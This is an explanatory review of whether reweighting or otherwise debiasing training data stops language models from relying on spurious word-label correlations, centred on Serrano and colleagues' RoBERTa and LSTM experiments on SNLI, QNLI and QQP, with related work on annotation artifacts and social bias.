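# Whether debiasing the training data is enough to stop language models learning spurious correlations

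## What is a spurious correlation in text, and how is training data debiased?

A spurious correlation in text is a statistical link between a feature of the input, often a single word, and the label a model has to predict, when the task itself does not justify that link. Language models trained on labelled examples tend to learn such links along with the patterns their developers wanted. Researchers call a spurious correlation a shortcut when a model relies on it to make predictions. The usual remedy is to "debias" the training data by dropping, adding or reweighting examples until the feature is no longer associated with one label, and then to train the same model on the result. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough, because a sentence contains much more than its individual words and a large model can learn from all of it.

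Much of the evidence comes from two tasks, natural language inference (NLI) and duplicate-question detection. In NLI, the system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). In duplicate-question detection, it reads two questions and decides whether they ask the same thing. Both tasks require comparing two texts, so a single word in one of them should not determine the answer.

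Four datasets recur in this work. The oldest is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a definitely true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false one. The other three datasets are part of *GLUE*, a benchmark of language understanding that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from these and several more. They made one of the three, QNLI, by cutting up an existing question-answering dataset.

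| Dataset | What the model compares | Labels | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A photo caption and a worker's new caption | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 550,000 |
| MNLI (or MultiNLI) | A sentence from speech, fiction, government reports or other sources, and a worker's new sentence | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 393,000 |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Contains the answer or not | 105,000 |
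| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Duplicate or not | 364,000 |

### The word "nobody"

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of the SNLI training examples containing the word "nobody" are labelled "contradiction", while 13 have some other label. The imbalance comes from how workers wrote the examples. When they needed a false caption, many of them denied the true one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a boy in a large pool, which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". The meaning of "nobody" doesn't explain the imbalance, since a sentence containing the word can follow from another sentence as easily as it can contradict one.

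SNLI contains many such traces. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that "sleeping" is associated with contradiction, presumably because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, because so many of the photographs show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and the sample caption shown to the workers contained "animals" and "outdoors".

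To measure how much these clues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 54%. They then tested three strong NLI systems of the time separately on the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best system scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may arise because the second group is harder in other ways, but a system that compared the two sentences should not lose twenty points when word clues in the hypothesis stop helping.

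### Measuring the link

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for whether a word is linked to a label more strongly than chance allows:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the training data, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p0 is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error, which is how far p̂ would typically be from p0 by chance.

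For "nobody" and contradiction, n = 2,368 + 13 = 2,381 and p̂ = 2,368/2,381 ≈ 0.995. The standard error is √(0.2222/2,381) ≈ 0.0097. The gap between 0.995 and 0.333 is 0.661, so z is 0.661/0.0097, or about 68. Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold of roughly z = 5, which corresponds to a 1% significance level corrected for testing all 28,000 words in the vocabulary.

Even a weak link between a word and a label can cross the threshold if the dataset is large enough. The formula can also be written as z = √n × (p̂ − p0)/√(p0(1 − p0)), so for a fixed gap between p̂ and p0, z grows with the square root of n. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased pool, discards a fraction r of those that pair a certain word with a certain label, and draws again. With two labels, the other label's share among examples with that word becomes 1/(2 − r).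 If the writer rejects one such example in ten, the share rises from 0.5 to about 0.526, a change too small to notice by eye. At 100 occurrences of the word, z is 0.5, well within chance. At 10,000 occurrences, z is 5.3, which is past the threshold. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased share.

There is some disagreement about whether these mild but well-attested links matter. Román Jaimes counts 33,127 occurrences of the word pair "in the" in SNLI hypotheses, and 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions, which puts the pair's z above 30. He treats the pair as noise and uses a measure that gives less weight to frequency, so that "nobody is" (1,784 occurrences, every one a contradiction) ranks first. Gardner and colleagues would keep such common words on the list, and their experiment supports this.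 They gave a model trained on SNLI one-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label against the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label in question 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words, which include ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they admit, so the size of the effect may be different in real sentences.

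### What counts as spurious

The test rests on a strong assumption. Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, is informative about the label, so each label is equally likely given any one word. (Where the labels are not equally common, as in QQP, the natural version is that examples containing the word have the same label proportions as the whole dataset.) They hold that all real language understanding is like this. Even "amazing" in a film review can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge the review from that word alone.

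*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) separates three senses of "spurious" that the literature tends to conflate. In the first, a correlation is spurious if there is no evident reason for it, as with "cat" and contradiction. In the second, it is spurious if it works on the examples at hand but fails to generalise to new contexts, whatever its origin. The third and broadest sense is the competency view, which counts any correlation between a single word and a label. The correlation between "amazing" and praise, for example, is not spurious in the first sense, because it has an obvious reason, but it is spurious in the third, and it will sometimes mislead a model.

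In an older usage among statisticians, a spurious correlation is one without a causal connection, which does not exactly match the other definitions either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Both follow the phase of the moon, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and could still be useful for prediction.

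Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argued against the competency view on causal grounds. Suppose that in some set of reviews both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment, as in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is therefore spurious in the causal sense, and it is also more likely to break when the reviewers change. Eisenstein then used a toy grammar to show that every word is uninformative only if several proportions balance exactly, for instance if negated and plain sentences are equally common under both labels. This almost never happens in a realistic grammar. Given enough text, a test for single-word correlations will therefore flag nearly every word, and someone who knows the task has to decide which of the flagged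 words are a threat.

This objection is serious for sentiment analysis. It is weaker for NLI and duplicate-question detection, where few people would defend a single word as evidence for the label. Serrano and colleagues chose those tasks for that reason. From here on, "spurious" describes a correlation that the task does not justify.

### From lexical bias to social bias

"Bias" also has two meanings here. Lexical bias is a correlation between the presence of a word and a label, either in the data or in a model's errors. Social bias is stereotyping a group of people or treating them worse. The word "nobody" is a clear example of lexical bias and has nothing to do with social bias.

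Lexical bias can carry social bias, though, when the words describe people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that the words most often accompanying gendered terms in SNLI included "mascara", "lipstick" and "knitting" for women, and "wrestling", "poker" and "suits" for men. They also had three language models write new hypotheses under SNLI's original instructions. When GPT-4 had to contradict a premise about women, its hypotheses leaned towards "suits", "men" and "business". When the premise was about a man, "bikini" was among the typical words. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn the stereotype that women and business suits are incompatible and use it to assign labels. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes a direct test for this, which pairs one premise with two hypotheses that differ only in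 gender and checks whether the predicted label changes. Proebsting and Poliak measured the data but did not test trained models in this way, and they found no comparably clear pattern for race or age.

### Changing the data or changing the model

Data-side interventions change the training examples or their weights, but not the model's architecture or the form of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimize. There are four main kinds.

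Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight, so that rare combinations of word and label count for more. For "nobody" to be equally associated with all three labels in SNLI, the 13 examples that aren't contradictions would together need twice the total weight of the 2,368 that are, or about 364 times as much weight per example.

Subsampling gets a similar balance by discarding examples at random from the common combinations, which can remove most of the data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes one standard version of MNLI in which the 206,175 training examples fall into six groups, according to their label and whether they contain a negation word. The smallest group has 1,521 examples, so cutting every group to that size would leave less than 5% of the data.

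Filtering removes examples, usually those that a simple or adversarial model solves too easily. This can create new spurious correlations. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, making it a clue to those labels.

Augmentation adds examples in which the word appears with other labels. In counterfactual data augmentation, the added examples are copies of existing ones with one attribute changed, such as the gender of the person described. Román Jaimes applied the idea to SNLI's giveaway word pairs. A language model rewrote the premise of each example so that the label changed, while the hypothesis, which contained the giveaway pair, stayed the same. A small model was then trained further on the original examples and their rewrites, mixed with a fresh sample of the original data in every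 round. This raised the share of examples it got right in both versions from 63.5% to 81.0%, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by about one point.

The same procedure produced the test pairs and the training pairs, so that result doesn't show whether the model had found some other clue. Within the rewritten pairs, "nobody is" also appears with contradiction half the time and entailment the other half, but never with neutral, so a model can still use it to rule out neutral. Machine-written text also has its own patterns. On the hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak collected from language models, a classifier that never saw the premise reached between 86% and 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. GPT-4's hypotheses contained "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Proebsting and Poliak used the raw output, whereas a careful augmentation project would filter it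 for quality.

Model-side interventions instead change the architecture, the training objective, how the weights update, or how the finished model makes predictions. One group of methods trains the main model alongside a deliberately weak one, in the hope that the weak model will learn the shortcuts and the main model will benefit less from using them. Reweighting is similar in that it also affects the loss, but it only changes how much each example counts.

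The choice between the two matters because of how language models are trained and which patterns they can fit. In pretraining, the first and longer phase, a model learns from large amounts of raw text. In fine-tuning, it learns a task such as NLI from labelled examples. Debiasing normally changes only the labelled examples, so any bias that remains may have come from the raw text. Capacity is the range of patterns a model can fit, and it generally grows with the number of adjustable parameters. A low-capacity classifier that adds up one score per word has little information left to use once the words are balanced across labels, but a large pretrained model can still use word pairs, sentence length, phrasing and combinations of these.

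Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race in which dataset builders filter out examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the filtered data. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense benchmark built this way, the first baseline scored 47% and a later model 93%. On its predecessor, SWAG, scores rose from 59% to 86%. They take this as a sign that bigger models pick up ever subtler spurious correlations, but the scores would look the same if the models had simply become better at the task. Experiments that deliberately balance the words and then examine the model's errors, like those of Serrano and colleagues, are therefore more informative than a leaderboard.

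## Does a language model stop using word correlations once the data is reweighted?

In the main experiment on this question, reweighting seems to have reduced a large pretrained model's dependence on individual words without ending it. Serrano and colleagues chose weights meant to balance thousands of words at once, then fine-tuned the same model on the original and reweighted versions of three datasets. After reweighting, there was still very strong evidence of lexical bias on SNLI and QQP. There was none on QNLI, where the evidence had been weak even before reweighting. How far this result extends to other ways of changing the training data depends on how well the weights balanced the words and on what the test for bias measures.

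### Usual and unusual labels

A word's usual-labels set contains the test examples that include the word and have the label most strongly associated with it in the training data. Its unusual-labels set contains the other test examples that include the word. In SNLI, the usual-labels set for "nobody" is the contradictions that include the word, and the unusual-labels set is the entailed and neutral pairs that include it.

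A model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction will do well on the first set and badly on the second, whereas a model that has not learned this shortcut should be about equally accurate on both. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models well, because the usual examples vastly outnumber the others.

Comparing the two sets also lets researchers use ordinary held-out data, even though that data contains the same correlations as the training set. Many earlier studies used test sets written to exclude the correlation of interest. Serrano and colleagues point out that such test sets very likely contain other correlations that nobody has noticed.

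With so many words, testing each one separately would have produced some positive results by chance, so they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label, leaving out stop words (very common words such as "the"). This gave 100 words for each of the two datasets with two labels and roughly 150 for SNLI, of which 137 occurred in the test set. The SNLI words for "neutral" include "birthday", "vacation", "winning" and "owner", which describe things a photograph rarely establishes. Those for "contradiction" include "couch", "tv" and "moon" as well as "nobody".

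Serrano and colleagues then pooled all the usual-labels sets into one large set and all the unusual-labels sets into another. Some examples went into both. For instance, a pair labelled "contradiction" that contains "sleeping" and "outdoors" is a usual example for "sleeping", which is associated with contradiction, and an unusual one for "outdoors", which is associated with entailment. Each shared example adds the same right or wrong answer to both pools, which pulls the two accuracies together and makes a gap harder to detect.

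### The permutation test

Even an unbiased model will rarely have exactly the same accuracy on two sets of examples. A permutation test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. It marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong, shuffles the marks across both sets, and works out how often the usual-labels set would get at least as many "right" marks as it really did.

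No simulation is necessary, because there are finitely many ways to shuffle and a formula counts them. If the two sets do not overlap, it is

p = Σ C(u, k) · C(v, m − k) / C(u + v, m), summed over all k ≥ c

Here u and v are the sizes of the usual-labels and unusual-labels sets, m is the total number of correct answers, and c is the number of correct answers in the usual-labels set. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items.

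Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 usual examples right and 6 of 10 unusual ones. There are C(20, 15) = 15,504 ways to distribute 15 correct answers over 20 examples, and 2,352 of them put at least nine among the usual examples. A gap at least this large would therefore arise by chance with probability 2,352/15,504 (p ≈ 0.15), so it is poor evidence of bias.

The test is one-sided, so only higher accuracy on the usual examples counts as evidence. A p-value close to 1 would mean the model did better on the unusual ones.

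### How the weights balance thousands of words

The weights would be easy to work out if "nobody" were the only word to balance, as the earlier calculation for its 13 unusual examples showed. But each example contains many words and has only one weight. If a contradiction contains both "nobody" and "outdoors", there is reason to lower its weight because "nobody" appears in far too many contradictions, and reason to raise it because "outdoors" appears in too few.

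In her doctoral thesis, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) also notes that an example with a below-average weight may still gain influence for one of its words if the other examples with that word have even lower weights. The data therefore can't be sorted into majority examples to drop and minority examples to keep.

Serrano and colleagues therefore treated the choice of weights as an optimisation problem. Each training example i gets a weight qᵢ, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a word j and a label y, the weighted share of the label is

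q(y | j) = (total weight of examples with word j and label y) / (total weight of examples with word j)

The goal is for this share to equal 1/L for every word and label, where L is the number of labels. SNLI has three labels, so each should account for a third of every word's weighted occurrences.

To keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, they wrote each weight as a softmax, qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where sᵢ can be any number. They then searched for the values of s that minimise the sum of squared gaps:

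Σⱼ Σᵧ (q(y | j) − 1/L)²

During fine-tuning, they multiplied the loss on example i by qᵢ times the number of training examples. This makes the average multiplier 1, so equal weights would leave training unchanged.

The procedure covered every word that occurred at least 100 times in a training set, including the stop words left out of the bias test. The only exceptions were words that never appeared with one of the labels, since weighting cannot balance a word across labels when one label has no examples of it. This excluded "recess" in SNLI, and "gobi" and "weakest" in QQP.

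To check the result, they measured each word's imbalance, the absolute gap between its weighted label shares and the target, and averaged it over all words and labels.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Average imbalance before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | −30% |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | −71% |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | −69% |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | nearly four times higher |

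If a word favours one of three labels and the other two lose equally, an imbalance of 0.057 means that the favoured label accounts for about 42% of the word's occurrences instead of 33%, and an imbalance of 0.040 means about 39%. With two equally common labels, QNLI's figures correspond to shares of 54% before reweighting and 51% after.

The reweighting therefore came close to its goal on QNLI but not on SNLI. The average may make SNLI look worse than it was for the words that mattered most. Most of the 137 words in the bias test became better balanced, often by a lot, and only two clearly became less balanced. Reweighting weakened SNLI's word correlations, but many remained.

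QQP's starting figure is harder to interpret because the paper describes the measure in two ways. The formula compares each word's label shares with an equal split, but the results caption describes a comparison with the label shares in the whole dataset. QQP has more non-duplicates than duplicates, so under the formula an uninformative word would count as imbalanced. Some of the 0.154 would then come from the overall mix of labels rather than from individual words.

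On MNLI, the method nearly quadrupled the imbalance from 0.022. Serrano and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because MNLI's words were already unusually well balanced. This explains why the imbalance did not fall, but not why it rose, since leaving all the weights equal would have kept it at 0.022.

One possible reason is that the optimiser was minimising something slightly different from the reported average. A footnote mentions a variant of the objective that multiplies each gap by the total weight of the examples containing the word. If the experiments used that variant, common words would dominate the objective, whereas the reported average counts a word with 100 occurrences as much as one with 100,000. The optimiser could then reduce the gaps for common words while increasing them for rare ones.

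It is also unclear whether the 0.040 imbalance left in SNLI is a limit of the data or only of the optimiser. SNLI has about 549,000 weights to adjust and only 11,598 conditions to meet (3,866 words times three labels). Multiplying each condition by the word's total weight makes it linear in the weights, so a linear-programming solver could in principle determine whether an exact solution exists. Serrano and colleagues do not report checking this.

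### The RoBERTa-large results

They left MNLI out of the next step because its reweighted version was more biased than the original. On the other three datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model from 2019, for 15 passes over the training data. They trained three models on each original dataset and three on each reweighted one, with a different random seed each time and all other settings the same. The reweighted models' accuracy on validation data was within about one percentage point of the original models' accuracy.

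| Dataset | p-values, original data | p-values, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

On SNLI, all three reweighted models have higher p-values than all three original ones, so the evidence of bias is weaker after reweighting. It is still overwhelming, because with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴, chance is not a realistic explanation for the gap.

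The QQP results vary much more. Two of the reweighted models show far weaker evidence of bias than any of the original models, but the third has a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰, lower than that of one original model. The three reweighted models differ only in their random seed. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much reweighting typically helps.

QNLI does not fit the general conclusion. The models trained on the original data gave mixed evidence of bias, with two of the three p-values below 0.05, and those trained on the reweighted data gave none. The weights also came closest to balancing the words on this dataset. The RoBERTa results are therefore compatible with the more optimistic hypothesis that reweighting works when it reduces the imbalance enough. However, the same paper reports strong evidence of bias in a smaller model trained from scratch on the reweighted QNLI data.

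### How large is the remaining bias?

The p-values show that a gap exists on SNLI and QQP, but not how large it is, because they depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the gap. In the earlier example, 9 of 10 correct against 6 of 10 gave a p-value of about 0.15. The same rates on 1,000 examples each give a p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁶.

A small gap in accuracy can also produce a tiny p-value. If a model got 91% of 10,000 usual examples right and 89% of 10,000 unusual ones, the p-value would be about 10⁻⁶, which is between the p-values of the two less biased QQP models. A gap of two percentage points might not matter much in practice, but a gap of twenty would. Serrano and colleagues don't report the accuracies on the two sets or the sizes of the sets, so readers can't tell whether the actual gaps are closer to two points or twenty.

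We can still use the p-values to estimate how much the gap changed. Each p-value corresponds to a gap of a certain number of standard errors. For each dataset, that number is roughly proportional to the gap itself, because the test examples were the same before and after reweighting and overall accuracy barely changed. Averaging over the three seeds gives the following estimates.

| Dataset | Fall in the data's word imbalance | Gap before, in standard errors | Gap after |
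|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 30% | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| QQP | 69% | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| QNLI | 71% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

By this rough measure, the gap between usual and unusual examples shrank by about 30% on SNLI and 36% on QQP, and almost vanished on QNLI. On SNLI, the model's gap fell about as much as the data's imbalance, as expected if the model simply reflected the remaining correlation. The match may be a coincidence, since the words in the bias test probably became more balanced than the average word did. QQP is better evidence that a model can keep relying on correlations after they weaken in the data, because the imbalance fell by more than two thirds and the gap by only about one third. However, the estimate of the QQP gap depends heavily on the one seed that hardly improved.

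After reweighting, SNLI had an imbalance of 0.040 and QQP had 0.047, close to the 0.042 of the original QNLI data. So the two datasets where the models stayed biased were still about as imbalanced as an unmodified dataset that gave only weak evidence of bias. The comparison is not exact, because SNLI has three labels and the sizes of the test sets are unknown, but it does mean that the experiments never really tested the effect of word-balanced data on SNLI or QQP.

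Serrano and colleagues conclude that developers can't treat bias reduction purely as a data problem. The RoBERTa results alone support the narrower claim that partly balancing single words leaves a detectable bias on two of the three datasets. The broader conclusion also rests on their measurements of word pairs, which became less balanced as single words became more balanced.

### Are unusual examples simply harder?

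The test assumes that an unbiased model would be equally accurate on both sets. That would be false if the unusual examples were harder for some reason unrelated to the word.

Mislabelled examples are one such reason. Serrano and colleagues discuss the word "favorite", which is strongly associated with "neutral" in SNLI because a photograph can hardly show what someone's favourite thing is. When a pair with "favorite" has another label, the worker may have written a poor example or misunderstood the task. They mention that this might make the unusual training examples less useful to learn from. The same problem would affect the test set, though. If an unusual test example has the wrong label, a model that read both sentences perfectly would still be marked wrong, and the error would count as evidence of bias.

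The mix of labels in each set may also affect the result. The test counts a word in either the premise or the hypothesis, and the SNLI list for "contradiction" includes "man" and "woman", which are very common in photo captions. Since every caption has one hypothesis for each label, a word in the premise occurs about equally often with all three labels and doesn't help predict the label. But when "man" appears only in the premise, the test still counts the pair as usual if it is a contradiction and as unusual otherwise. If models are generally more accurate on contradictions than on neutral pairs, this alone would raise accuracy on the usual-labels set. If they are less accurate on contradictions, it would hide some of the real bias. Pooling words from all three labels should offset only part of this effect, because some words are much more frequent than others.

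There is some direct evidence that examples with helpful words are easier. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) split the MNLI evaluation pairs by whether a classifier like that of Gururangan and colleagues could guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They then gave both groups to OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, with an instruction. Although nobody had fine-tuned the model on MNLI's labels, it got 93.6% of the guessable pairs right and 87.4% of the others.

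This finding may arise because guessable pairs are more clear-cut, for instance because a blunt denial of the premise is easy to recognise as a contradiction, or because the model picked up the same word associations from its pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs of such associations when they removed the premise, as accuracy fell by 18 points less on the guessable pairs than on the rest. Either way, a gap between usual and unusual examples does not by itself prove that a model learned a shortcut from its fine-tuning data.

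This objection is weaker against the comparison before and after reweighting. Reweighting changed only the training, so the difficulty of the test examples was the same for both groups of models and can't explain why the gap shrank. It could explain part of the gap that remained. Researchers could check this by measuring how often human readers agree with the labels in each test set, or by swapping the word in question for a neutral one and seeing whether the model's prediction changes.

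Because pooling gives each model a single p-value, it also can't show whether the bias is spread over all the words or comes from a few very frequent ones. The bias test leaves out stop words, so it probably gives little information about "no" and "not". Neither word appears on the published SNLI list, even though negation is one of the best-known clues in NLI data.

### Limits of the experiment and later evidence

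Serrano and colleagues studied supervised classification of short English texts. They point out that short texts probably made the reweighting easier, because fewer words can occur together in one example. With whole documents, each example's weight would have to help balance many more words at once. Splitting text into words at the spaces also works better for English than for many other languages, so the list of features and the results could differ in other languages. They add that no list of features can be complete, and that reweighting may change the balance of an unlisted feature without anyone noticing.

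Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment or a version on a newer model. Serrano's thesis reports the same RoBERTa p-values and adds runs only for the models trained from scratch. One of these did not show the original bias, so she writes that rebalancing doesn't "typically" remove it.

Later studies show that word clues still matter for recent models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on NLI pairs that none of them could have seen, because the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid the best-known clues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs, compared with 37% to 57% on the others. When they kept only nouns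 and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept less of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

The same models classified 93% to 98% of the clue-free pairs correctly when the text was intact, so they can do the task without the clues. The samples were small (168 and 148 pairs), and in most cases only one volunteer had checked the label. The clue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

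Machine-written training data has giveaway patterns of its own and also shares some of SNLI's. Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple word-based classifier on SNLI hypotheses. It correctly labelled 64% of SNLI's own test hypotheses and 82% of those written by GPT-4. Neither study reweighted any data, so it is still unknown whether the RoBERTa result would hold for a current model.

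## Does the remaining bias come from pretraining?

Reweighting changed only the labelled examples, so the word associations that remained in RoBERTa-large may have come from its pretraining text. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this idea the "bias transfer hypothesis" when the associations are social stereotypes. They say RoBERTa was pretrained on 165 GB of text from Wikipedia, books, news and other web pages.

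Ordinary web text doesn't come with entailment labels, so pretraining is unlikely to have taught an NLI model directly that "nobody" goes with "contradiction". But pretraining could have an indirect effect. For instance, it may teach a model that "nobody" is similar to "never" and "not", so that whatever the model learns about one of these words in fine-tuning carries over to the others. The simplest way to find out whether pretraining is responsible is to train a model without it.

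### Models trained from scratch

Serrano and colleagues did this with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Their LSTMs had three layers and were bidirectional, meaning they read each text forwards and backwards. For each dataset, the researchers trained one LSTM on the original data and one on the reweighted data, each with a single random seed.

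An LSTM represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often take embeddings from a model trained on a large outside collection of text, but that would have introduced the influence of pretraining, which the experiment was meant to exclude. Serrano and colleagues instead built the embeddings from each LSTM's own training set, using the same example weights, so the LSTMs trained on reweighted data learned only from that data.

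The table gives the p-values from the same permutation test as before and the standard errors converted from them, as in the RoBERTa estimates.

| Dataset | p-value, original data | p-value, reweighted data | Gap before, in standard errors | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² | 54 | 59 |

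All six LSTMs scored well above chance on the usual-labels set. Something in the reweighted training data must therefore be enough to produce the bias without pretraining.

The paper's summary of these results is wrong about QQP. Serrano and colleagues write that the p-values rose after reweighting, as they had for RoBERTa, but remained tiny. This is true of SNLI and QNLI, but on QQP the p-value fell by about 124 orders of magnitude, so the evidence of bias became stronger.

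That drop is only about five standard errors. The three RoBERTa models trained on reweighted QQP data differed only in their random seeds, and their results varied by almost as much. With one LSTM per condition, we can't tell whether reweighting made the bias on QQP worse or the second seed was unlucky. The small improvement on SNLI could also come from a change of seed. Only the drop on QNLI, about ten standard errors, is clearly larger than the differences between seeds. Serrano's thesis later added more runs, including the one mentioned earlier that did not show the original bias.

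### Why QNLI matters

On QNLI, the pretrained models showed mixed evidence of bias before reweighting and none after it. The LSTMs showed overwhelming evidence before reweighting and strong evidence after it. If pretraining were the main source of the bias, we would expect stronger evidence of bias in the pretrained models than in the LSTMs.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that the bias on QNLI has "entirely separate causes" from the training data. This seems too strong, because the LSTMs had no other data to learn from, and reweighting that data cut their gap by about 60%. A more cautious conclusion is that single-word imbalance accounts for much, but not all, of the LSTMs' bias on QNLI.

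The QNLI result also helps address the possibility that the remaining bias comes from words that are still imbalanced. The RoBERTa experiments couldn't rule this out, because they found remaining bias only on the two datasets whose words were still noticeably imbalanced. On QNLI, reweighting had left the average word split about 51 to 49 between the two labels, and the LSTM was still biased. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that balancing individual words isn't enough, although it comes from a single run. The unusual examples may also have been harder for other reasons, and a weaker model would probably struggle with them more.

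### Did pretraining reduce the bias?

On the original data, RoBERTa's gaps averaged 10.7 standard errors on SNLI, 2.0 on QNLI and 9.4 on QQP, and the LSTMs' gaps were much larger. This may be because pretraining has already taught a model a lot about how sentences relate to each other, so it relies less on individual words. An LSTM trained from scratch has to learn English and the task from the same examples, and individual words are among the easiest patterns to learn.

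However, besides being pretrained, RoBERTa-large is far larger than these LSTMs, and it is a transformer, which compares all the words in a text with each other directly instead of reading them in order. Either difference could explain its smaller gap. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to train a transformer of the same size from random starting weights on the same data. Serrano and colleagues did not do this, so their experiment leaves open whether pretraining adds to lexical bias, reduces it or does both.

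### Poor examples and too few of them

If the bias doesn't need pretraining, something in the reweighted data may cause it. Serrano and colleagues mainly point to word pairs, but they also suggest two explanations that would apply even if single words were the only clues available.

The unusual examples may be of poor quality, as may be the case for the SNLI pairs that contain "favorite" but aren't labelled "neutral". Reweighting gives such examples more influence over training, so if many are wrong, it also gives their errors more influence.

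The other explanation is that the examples with unusual labels lack variety. Reweighting can give the 13 training examples in which a sentence with "nobody" is entailed or neutral as much influence as the more than two thousand in which it is a contradiction, but it doesn't add new ones. With so few different examples to learn from, the model may do worse on new examples with those labels, even after reweighting.

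Developers should check and correct the labels of the unusual examples if quality is the problem, but they need to collect new examples if the problem is variety. Serrano and colleagues tested neither explanation, and both fit SNLI better than QNLI. The explanation for "favorite" depends on how SNLI's workers wrote captions, whereas QNLI came from an existing question-answering dataset. QNLI's average word was also only mildly imbalanced to begin with (about 54 to 46), so it had nearly as many unusual examples as usual ones. The words in the bias test may have been more imbalanced, but a shortage of variety is still a less natural explanation for QNLI.

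### The same transformer with and without pretraining

Steed and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the LSTM experiment, although they studied social bias instead of lexical bias. They fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on two tasks, once from its pretrained weights and ten times from random ones.

In the first task, the model had to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. Steed and colleagues counted "she/her" biographies as women's and "he/him" biographies as men's. For each occupation, they divided the share of women's biographies that the model classified correctly by the share of men's. A ratio below 1 for surgeons, for example, means that the model correctly classified a smaller share of female surgeons than of male ones.

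The models with and without pretraining had very similar biases, with a correlation of 0.93 between their results across the 28 occupations. Their accuracy was not very different either, at 86.3% with pretraining and 80.4% without. This comparison agrees with the LSTM result and is easier to interpret because both models had the same architecture.

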